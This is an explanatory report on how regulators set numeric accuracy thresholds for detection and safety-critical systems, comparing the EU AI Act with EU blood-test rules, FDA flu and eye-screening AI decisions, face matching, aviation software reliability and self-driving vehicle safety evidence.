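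Finally, the provider has to choose the lowest acceptable result. Dermatologists are a natural comparison, but the provider could use the average dermatologist or the best, and could require the software to outperform them on recall alone or on false alarms too. If the software will replace yearly specialist checks for high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that it should outperform dermatologists. If it only assists family doctors who examine the general population, a lower standard may be enough. When the software does something that nobody did before, the provider has no human result to compare it with and has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

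Suppose the provider requires at least 90 percent recall because that is what local dermatologists achieve. The cautious version's measured recall of 95 percent passes. But its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so it fails if the provider wants 95 percent confidence that the true figure is at least 90. It also fails if recall has to reach 90 percent for every skin tone. The provider can use the same test results to justify selling the product or holding it back, depending on the rule it wrote.

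### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

Article 15 can be criticised for letting private organisations, rather than an elected body, decide how much harm the public should bear, such as how many melanomas a detector may miss. If the accuracy standard contains a minimum value, a committee of private standards bodies will have chosen it. If it doesn't, each provider will choose its own, even though it earns money only if its product passes.

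The committee's secrecy makes the objection more serious. ETUC says that all the committee's ongoing projects are confidential. A writer for the AI Standards Hub says that understanding its work used to require insider access or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It criticised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas and minutes, according to the Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In the letter, the Ombudsman calls these "significant issues" because harmonised standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished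 standards but did not rule on documents from the drafting process. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

More openness would let the public see how the committee reached its decisions. But if the committee leaves acceptable error rates to providers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, openness would not help much with those rates.

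The Act places some limits on providers. They have to justify their measures in writing, and national authorities can reject the result and impose fines of up to €15 million. A melanoma detector classed as high-risk because it is a medical device also has to pass an outside assessment before anyone can sell it. Providers of recruitment software can assess their own compliance, so the objection is stronger for them.

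An authority that investigates a provider has to argue its case without a numeric threshold, as Ofcom does over age inference. The provider may also have followed the harmonised standard and so benefit from the presumption of conformity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside reviewers may also lack the access and resources to examine a provider's choices. Legal scholars have begun to suggest how authorities could reason about such cases. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, proposes tests for what counts as appropriate risk reduction, with stricter controls where the risk is greater. Levy and Perl propose instead that a public authority set the maximum failure rate, as part of a scheme for statistical certification.

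The main defence of the open wording is that no single figure could suit both medical triage and recruitment. Suppose 500 people apply for one job and 50 of them could do it well. Software with 50 percent recall would find 25 of the 50, which may be enough for the employer because it is already more than they can interview. A triage tool that missed half of all melanomas would be dangerous. The recruitment software may still be discriminating, however, if most of the 25 good candidates it misses are women or over 50.

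The correct answers are also harder to establish in recruitment. A biopsy can usually show whether a mole was cancerous, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute because they may only reflect earlier managers' preferences.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across such varied uses. As with the UK's content detectors, this is a good argument against a single figure for all uses, but not against separate figures for narrow ones. Regulators and doctors could agree on a measure, a set of test images and a minimum recall for software that replaces yearly skin checks. EU law already sets such numbers for certain blood tests. A minimum recall for recruitment software would be much harder to defend, since nobody knows which rejected applicants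 were suitable. Compliance with a limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups could at least be measured, because that doesn't require knowing who was suitable.

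## Blood tests and face matching, where rules state numbers

Several agreed accuracy standards exist outside online safety, although Ofcom said it had found no precedent for one. EU law has set accuracy requirements for HIV and hepatitis tests since 2002, a US rule sets a minimum accuracy for rapid flu tests, and US government guidelines limit how often face-matching software may accept the wrong person.

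### The EU's figures for HIV and hepatitis tests

Laboratories usually screen donated blood for HIV by looking for antibodies, proteins the immune system makes in response to the virus. If the test misses an infected donation, the patient who receives the blood may catch HIV. If it flags a healthy donor, the blood service loses a donation and has to do more tests.

The current figures are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which has applied since 25 July 2024. The European Commission wrote these "common specifications" itself because some legal requirements had no harmonised standards and faulty tests endanger public health. According to the Commission's *Common specifications* page, manufacturers must follow them or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to write specifications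 when standards are missing.

The table shows some of the requirements. The sample numbers are minimums.

| What the test looks for | Positive samples | Required recall | Negative samples | Required specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV antibodies, laboratory test | 400 of HIV-1, 100 of HIV-2 | All samples | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| HIV antibodies, rapid test | 400 of HIV-1, 100 of HIV-2 | All samples | 1,000 | 99% |
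| Hepatitis C antibodies, laboratory test | 400 | All samples | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Hepatitis B, laboratory test | 400 | At least equal to a comparison product | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Hepatitis D antibodies | 100 | 98% | 200 | 98% |
| Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 10 | 90% | 5,000 | 99.5% |

The regulation sets both a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, but it is stricter about missed positives. An HIV test fails if it misses a single positive sample, while a laboratory test may wrongly flag up to 25 of 5,000 donors. For hepatitis B, the threshold is benchmarked against one existing product.

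Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, is so rare that ten samples may not exist. In that case the manufacturer tests between six and nine, and the product is allowed to miss one. The Commission still set a number despite the scarcity of samples, but it had to accept much weaker proof.

### How the regulation fixes the test

A manufacturer could find 500 easy HIV samples and 5,000 unusually healthy donors. The regulation makes this difficult by specifying the samples as well as the score:

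- The HIV-1 samples must include 40 that do not belong to subtype B, and at least three of every available subtype.
- For laboratory tests, 25 positive samples must be no more than a day old.
- The donors must come from at least two donation centres, as a consecutive series that includes first-time donors.
- The manufacturer must also test samples likely to cause false alarms, such as those from pregnant women or people with related infections.

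The manufacturer also needs at least 30 "seroconversion panels", each a series of samples from a person whose body is just starting to make antibodies. Early in an infection there are too few antibodies to find. The regulation defines these early samples separately and requires only that an antibody test's performance during this period match the state of the art. The requirement to find every positive sample therefore covers only infections that have already produced the marker the test is designed to detect.

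If the new test and the reference test disagree about a sample, the manufacturer has to resolve the disagreement as far as possible. It can use another device or method, review the patient's diagnosis, or test a later sample from the same person. A wrong label in this field is usually a mistake that more evidence can correct, unlike a dispute over what counts as terrorism.

A test that detects HIV in all 500 required samples could still miss some infections. By the rule of three, passing shows with 95 percent confidence that the test detects at least about 99.4 percent of similar samples, so it could miss up to 0.6 percent. For HIV-2 alone, with 100 samples, it could miss up to about 3 percent. Three samples of a rare subtype are almost no evidence, since a test that detected only 37 percent of that subtype would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all three.

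The specificity requirement applies to results in the tested sample, so meeting it doesn't guarantee the product's actual specificity. A test that wrongly flags exactly 0.5 percent of healthy donors would average 25 false positives in 5,000 and pass only slightly more than half the time, which gives manufacturers a good reason to aim for higher specificity than the law requires.

The samples can be hard to collect even in medicine. The industry body MedTech Europe objected that some were very difficult to obtain, but the Commission kept disputed parts of the text, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Manufacturers also had two decades of practice in meeting numeric requirements. The earlier *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* already required virus tests to meet sensitivity and specificity figures set out in tables. In 2022 the Commission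 started from those figures and updated them where necessary.

### The second test

A specificity of 99.5 percent would be poor if a positive result were the final answer. Suppose a blood service screens one million donors, 100 of whom have HIV antibodies. The test finds all 100 but also flags about 5,000 donors without them, so its precision, the share of positive results that are correct, is only about 2 percent.

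Laboratories follow a positive result with a confirmatory test. An HIV confirmatory test must produce no false positives among at least 200 donors and 200 hospital patients. It may call a truly positive sample "confirmed positive" or "indeterminate", but never "negative". Doctors investigate indeterminate results further, so the test does not have to classify every difficult sample as positive or negative.

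By the rule of three, a confirmatory test with no errors in 400 samples could still wrongly confirm up to about 0.75 percent of healthy people. At that rate, about 37 of the 5,000 healthy people in the example would receive a false confirmation, and precision would rise from 2 percent to 73 percent.

That calculation assumes that samples which confuse the first test are no harder than usual for the second. For hepatitis B, the regulation requires manufacturers to check this directly by running the confirmatory test on at least ten samples, if available, that a first-line test wrongly flagged. The confirmatory test must clear all of them. Ten samples provide only weak evidence, since a test that wrongly confirmed a quarter of such samples would still have about a 6 percent chance of clearing all ten. But the check does measure how often the second test fails when the first has already failed,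 which is the right quantity to measure.

Blood donations that pass the first test get no confirmatory test, so the regulation sets a strict requirement for recall in the first test and a looser one for false positives.

### Flu tests and a target that changes

HIV antibodies are a fairly stable target, but flu viruses change every year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless set a minimum accuracy for rapid flu tests in an order published in the Federal Register (2017). Doctors' offices were using these tests widely, and evidence showed that many performed badly. False negatives could leave patients without antiviral drugs, and false positives could lead to unnecessary prescriptions.

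Manufacturers can compare their product with an approved genetic test. The product must then match at least 80 percent of that test's positive results for each of the two main types of flu, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Section 866.3328*. This measure, called positive percent agreement, is calculated like recall, but from another test's results, which may be wrong. The rule has separate criteria for products compared with viral culture, in which a laboratory grows the virus from the patient's sample.

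The rule also sets a minimum for the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, which stops a manufacturer from passing on a few lucky results. A product that detects eight of ten cases scores 80 percent, but the lower end of its interval is about 44 percent. Detecting 80 of 100 cases gives the same score but raises the lower end to about 71 percent.

Because the virus changes, manufacturers must test their products every year against the strains in circulation, and again in an emergency. The FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention committed to making a shared panel of viruses available to all manufacturers. Manufacturers had one year to bring existing products into compliance. One commenter asked for more time, but the FDA refused because poor tests posed a risk to public health.

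A regulator can keep the required percentage and change the test samples, which weakens the argument that a numeric threshold only works for a target that stays the same. Yearly testing may not be enough for online abuse, though, because the people who share it can deliberately adapt to a particular detector.

### The first autonomous eye screening system

The FDA took a different approach to IDx-DR, the first AI system it authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it to detect more than mild cases in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

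The evidence came from a manufacturer-funded trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers at an independent centre graded those images by majority vote to produce the reference answers.

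The researchers discussed the performance goals with the FDA beforehand and fixed the software and its cut-off before the trial began.

| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system exceeded both goals, finding 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. The trial passed its formal statistical test, which was to show that true recall was above 75 percent, but it did not show with 95 percent confidence that recall was above 85 percent. The system would have had to find about 179 patients for the whole confidence interval to be above 85 percent. A law requiring "at least 85 percent recall" would need to specify which of these tests applies.

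Another ambiguity is how to count patients without a usable result. The software rejected the images of 33 patients as too poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. If those ten count as missed, recall falls to 83 percent and the system fails its goal. If they count as detected, because the instructions send such patients for a retest or to a specialist, recall rises to 88 percent. The trial left them out of the calculation and reported separately that the system produced a result for 96.1 percent of patients with a reference grade.

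The trial also shows how much a score depends on where the test takes place. An almost identical system had achieved 97 percent recall on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to ordinary clinic staff taking the photographs and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the experts in the trial saw more of the retina than the software did. A regulator who accepted the laboratory score would have overestimated how well the product worked in a clinic.

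Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists found between 33 and 73 percent of cases by examining the eye directly. An 85 percent goal was therefore demanding by human standards, although those studies involved different patients.

### Why the goals did not become a rule

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, said the 85 and 82.5 percent thresholds reflected expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements". But the FDA did not write either figure into the rule for later products. That rule requires manufacturers to measure recall, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under realistic conditions. They must report a confidence interval for each measure and include a summary in the product's labelling. The version in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* on eCFR, the US government's online collection of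 regulations, still contained no minimum in August 2026.

Later products therefore met different tests. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022 for the same task, had goals of recall above 82 percent and specificity above 87 percent, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* page. It scored about 93 and 91 percent in a study of 531 people. An updated IDx-DR had to be substantially equivalent to its predecessor, and the manufacturer tested it on data from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page.

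A product with 83 percent recall and 88 percent specificity would meet the AEYE-DS goals but fail the original IDx-DR ones. A product with 86 percent recall and 84 percent specificity would meet the IDx-DR goals but fail the AEYE-DS ones. Setting goals product by product lets the FDA consider the camera, the patients and the size of the trial. But the next manufacturer cannot look up the required accuracy in the rule, and patients cannot tell whether two cleared products met the same standard.

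*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the manufacturer's staff, reports on three trials of AEYE-DS involving more than 1,200 patients. With several products and repeated trials, the FDA could probably now choose a common minimum accuracy for eye-screening products. It already sets a minimum for flu tests, so it has no general objection to numbers and has chosen not to set one for eye screening.

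A common minimum would still be a poor measure of how many people keep their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that most evidence on AI eye screening comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that track what happens to patients. If a system has a recall of 87 percent but only half of the patients it correctly refers see a specialist, at most 44 percent of those with the disease are treated.

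### Face matching at login

When someone logs in to a government service with their face, the software compares a new image with one stored for that account. A false match occurs when it accepts two different people as the same person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the current US rules. While revising them, NIST tightened the maximum false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Better technology made the change possible, and the new limit is closer to the one in an industry certification programme run by the FIDO Alliance.

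If impostors are the cases to catch, one false match in 10,000 is 99.99 percent recall. That is four nines, which would be extremely hard to demonstrate for illegal images. It is feasible here because a tester can create an impostor by pairing photographs of any two people. With n people, the number of different pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Only 250 people produce 31,125 pairs, more than the 30,000 error-free cases that the rule of three requires. But each face appears in 249 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a convincing test needs far more people. Still, photographs of willing adults are legal to hold and easy to collect.

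The false match rate, measured on random pairs of people, shows how often one person happens to resemble another closely enough to pass. It does not cover impostors who wear masks or feed fake video into the system. The current guidelines add separate requirements for detecting "injection attacks" such as fake video, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A regulator could divide the problem of online harm in the same way, with a recall threshold for ordinary cases and a separate requirement to withstand attacks.

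Limiting false matches requires a stricter cut-off, which also rejects more genuine users. NIST can accept some of these rejections because a person whose face fails to match can log in another way.

### Police cameras and the size of a watchlist

Live facial recognition uses similar software for a different purpose. Police cameras scan people in a public place and compare each face with a watchlist of wanted people. A passer-by who is not on the list can now match any of the people on it. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people on the watchlist, and the comparisons are independent, then:

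chance of a false alert = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Software that just met NIST's login limit of one false match in 10,000 would raise a false alert for about 63 percent of innocent passersby if it checked each of them against a watchlist of 10,000 people.

The software that British police use does far better than that. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested it for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). At a cut-off of 0.6, it recognised 89 percent of the people on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both rates work out to about one false match in 60 million comparisons.

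Suppose 60,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The system would find about 18 and raise about ten false alerts, so its precision would be 64 percent. If only two of the 60,000 were on the watchlist, precision would fall to about 15 percent.

The cut-off is an operational choice that can affect racial disparities as well as the total number of errors. At 0.64, the laboratory recorded no false alerts. At settings below 0.6, it found that Black people received significantly more false alerts than others. A police force that lowered the cut-off below 0.6 to catch more suspects could therefore introduce a racial disparity that was not statistically detectable at 0.6.

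From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and on a single body to oversee it. An accuracy figure in such a framework would mean little unless the law also specified the match-score cut-off and the largest permitted watchlist. A limit on false alerts per passer-by would be more useful than a limit per comparison, because a force that wanted a longer watchlist would need better software or a stricter cut-off to stay within the limit.

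Officers are meant to look at each match before they stop anyone, but this is a weaker second check than a confirmatory blood test. When the software wrongly matches two faces, the officer sees the same two faces and may be inclined to trust the result, whereas the laboratory looks for different evidence. Checking the person's identity can settle the question, but only after the police have stopped them.

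### What makes a number workable

Five conditions made these thresholds easier to set, and detection of terrorism and child abuse content meets few of them fully.

| Condition | HIV blood tests | Detection of terrorism and child abuse content |
|---|---|---|
| A stable target | Antibodies that change slowly | Stable for known images, but new material and evasion keep changing the rest |
| An agreed reference answer | Further tests and later samples settle most disputes | Often missing for terrorism, more often available for child abuse images |
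| Shared samples | Laboratories can store and exchange them | Few organisations may legally hold child abuse images |
| A fixed use | Screening donations or diagnosing patients | Anything from public posts to private messages, with or without reviewers |
| A second check | A different test looks for further evidence | A reviewer usually sees the same item again |

Some conditions matter more than others. Flu tests have a minimum accuracy even though the target changes every year, because the samples can change with it. The test for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease has one even though samples are scarce. Setting a minimum is much harder when there is no agreed reference answer, and this is the most serious obstacle for terrorism content.

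Child abuse images are a more promising case for a numeric threshold. Reviewers can agree on many of them, and a known image does not change, although people can edit copies of it. Testers mainly lack access to the samples, but an authorised body could test products on its own premises without distributing any images. Blood testing provides a model for this too, since EU law lets independent reference laboratories check manufacturers' claims about high-risk tests. Cost, which led Ofcom to drop independent testing, is therefore a bigger barrier here than any technical objection to a numeric threshold.

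Facial age estimation meets nearly all the conditions, and its usual second check, an identity document, provides different evidence from the face scan. It falls short mainly because its use is not fixed: services choose their own cut-offs and fallback checks. A rule could fix the use by setting the recall and false positive rate for a stated age limit and buffer, much as the blood test regulation sets separate figures for laboratory and rapid tests.

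## Aircraft and self-driving vehicles

People who want a law to require many nines of reliability often cite aviation. Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or nine nines per flight hour. But they use calculation to show that they meet this limit, because no test could run long enough, and they normally leave software out of the calculation.

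### Where one in a billion comes from

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes requires any catastrophic "failure condition", such as losing all pitch control, to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. The rule does not define "extremely improbable" numerically. The limit of one in a billion comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

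The guidance sets a stricter limit for each step up in severity. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
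| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit for each failure condition comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that accident rate equally among them allows each one in a billion flight hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for every one of them and still have ten times as many accidents as the goal allows.

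The FAA also applies the number somewhat flexibly, and may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion. Meeting the limit gives a manufacturer only some of the evidence it needs, because the calculation is uncertain. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA does not use the probability limits. Evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios for calculating a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

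### How engineers calculate it

Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

That is ten times better than the limit, and it relies on a failure rate that the manufacturer can measure. For a rate of one in 100,000, the rule of three requires a test of 300,000 hours, which takes 100 computers about four months.

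The result depends on its assumptions. If a broken backup is detected only at inspections every 1,000 hours, the backup is out of action about 0.5 percent of the time, and the chance of losing both computers rises to about 50 in a billion per hour. Inspecting the backup every 20 hours would reduce that to one in a billion. Section 25.1309 therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical.

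A shared weakness has a similar effect. If one computer failure in 1,000 comes from a power fault that also disables the other computer, both fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. Engineers can make this less likely by giving each computer its own power supply and housing.

Testing the pair directly would be impractical because, by the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even in service, the aircraft never fly that many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one such failure in the fleet's lifetime is about 10 percent. That implies about 100 million flight hours, a thirtieth of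 what the test would need.

### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Duplicating a program gives no protection against its faults, because both copies make the same mistake when they receive the same input. A software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, whereas two identical computers wear out at different times. The multiplication above therefore does not apply to copies of the same program.

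Aviation regulators rely on development assurance, which controls how engineers specify, write, check and test software. The standard requires more work when the possible failure is worse. At level A, the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard does not convert any level into a failure probability, so a level A program has no certified error rate.

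Aviation regulators thus audit software much as Ofcom plans to audit detectors. The main difference is that aviation regulators require more evidence where a failure would do more harm, whereas Ofcom's draft pass marks are the same for every tool.

### The case against proving extreme reliability by testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined three ways around the problem and rejected all of them. Both worked at NASA, where digital flight controls were an obvious concern.

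The simplest way to shorten testing is to run many copies of the system at once. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

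Another approach is to test the program, fix each fault, and use the trend to predict when the program will be reliable enough. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

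The remaining approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million inputs and receives one input a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

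Testing whether two versions fail independently is difficult for the same reason as testing for a very low failure rate: the failures are too rare to observe. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. A company that multiplies the miss rates of two content filters could also be wrong to assume independence, but the filters fail often enough for a test to reveal the error.

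Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If a tester knows nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for t hours without failing, then:

chance of surviving another s hours = t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. A tester can accept a shorter run only by starting with strong confidence in the program, and Littlewood and Strigini found little to justify such confidence. Even if a development team's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success.

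They also showed that debugging has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one.

These results apply less directly to content detectors. A flight computer handles a continuous stream of inputs, and testing it takes about as long as flying. A detector judges separate items, and a developer can test it on millions of them overnight. Butler and Finelli accepted that very fast testing could work for a slow system, and that a system receiving one input a day might need only about 16 months of testing. Testing a detector is limited by the supply of correctly labelled harmful cases rather than by computing speed.

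### The replies

Some engineers answered that nobody should assign probabilities to design faults. Others used the 1993 arguments to defend existing practice, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software without that demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed both positions in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted neither. In their view, the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, and settling that requires probabilities. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system, people deciding whether to use it should know that.

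They also clarified that their earlier article had not proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code is far easier to assess than an air traffic control network. Other writers had credited them with such a limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, makes a compatible argument in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, and warns that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He doubts that quantification is practical in every case, so he does not expect standards to require it.

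Another suggestion is to choose designs that are easier to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that reliability analysis is manageable only if a system has few interacting parts and its failures are simple to model. This advice suits a flight computer better than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned values.

Development assurance has not been shown to work as well as people assume. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that after 20 years the industry had not collected data on, for instance, how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

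Development assurance is even harder to apply to machine learning, because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows, so engineers cannot trace each line of code to a requirement. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Its approach, called learning assurance, extends development assurance to training data and the training process. Developers also have to measure the model's performance and estimate how much worse it could be on new data. The software assessment therefore includes measured error rates, but there is no single accuracy figure for all models.

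### Numbers in the rules for self-driving vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, contains the closest road equivalent to aviation's target. A footnote gives an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, that "could be considered" for vehicles entering the market.

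The regulation is binding, but its wording makes this figure optional. The manufacturer must set its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. It may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which under the regulation's definition means no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, and did not change the footnote.

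In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, asked for a stricter rule that would require more than today's level of safety and count serious injuries as well as deaths. Counting injuries would also produce evidence sooner. If serious injuries were 20 times as common as deaths, a tester would need only a twentieth of the distance to show that a vehicle caused no more of them than human drivers do.

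An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. The EU figure allows one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, but one per 100 million at 10 miles per hour, which is three times the rate.

The regulation's firm numbers apply to particular manoeuvres. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An authority can test these requirements on a track, but by the rule of three, even 59 successful runs would show only that the vehicle succeeds at least 95 percent of the time under those conditions.

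The EU takes its lane-change scenarios from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. A broader UN draft on automated driving relies mainly on audits, tests, on-road monitoring and a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents its argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making the roads safer overall, but it sets no maximum fatality rate. The careful-driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics give the average and someone has to estimate how much safer a careful driver is. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the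 average driver, showing that a vehicle was as safe as they are would take twice the test distance needed to show that it matched the average.

### How far a car would have to drive

RAND, a US research organisation, calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe as the average US driver. By the rule of three, that distance corresponds to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distances below are also for 95 percent confidence.

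| What the test has to show | Miles needed | Deaths during the test |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average US driver | 275 million | None |
| The same, with strong earlier evidence of safety | 69 million | None |
| Meets the EU's indicative figure at an average of 30 mph | 900 million | None |
| Safer than the average US driver, if its true death rate is 20 percent lower | About 5 billion | About 43 |

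The last row is approximate, but it is the most realistic for a large fleet, which will eventually be involved in deaths even if it is safer than human drivers. Distinguishing a rate of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from one of 1.09 takes dozens of deaths, so the public would have accepted the risk long before the proof was available.

The figure of 69 million comes from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses a cautious form of Bayesian inference. Before any road test, the tester states how confident the design evidence makes them, and the method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a way to use earlier knowledge without optimistic bias. The method greatly reduces the required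 test distance, but only if the initial confidence is justified, and the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence for that. The advantage largely disappears once deaths occur. With 43 deaths, the required distances are prohibitive under every method the 2020 paper compares.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and its fleet has kept growing. That total was almost half of RAND's distance and nearly twice the Bayesian distance, but about a fortieth of the 5 billion miles. A few years earlier, no operator was close to any of these three distances.

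The total overstates the evidence, however, because Waymo did not drive every mile with the same software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. A company that updated its software every month would need about 46,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, to drive 275 million miles on one version.

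A strict reset after each update seems too harsh, since most of the program stays the same and an update usually fixes known problems. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's public test data to see how often human drivers had to take over as the software changed. Such trends are informative, but an update can also introduce a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore concludes that each version still needs some road testing of its own.

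A rule would also have to define which deaths count. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi and dies, the robotaxi was involved but probably not at fault. Human fatality rates include such crashes, so a fair comparison has to include or exclude them for both human drivers and robotaxis.

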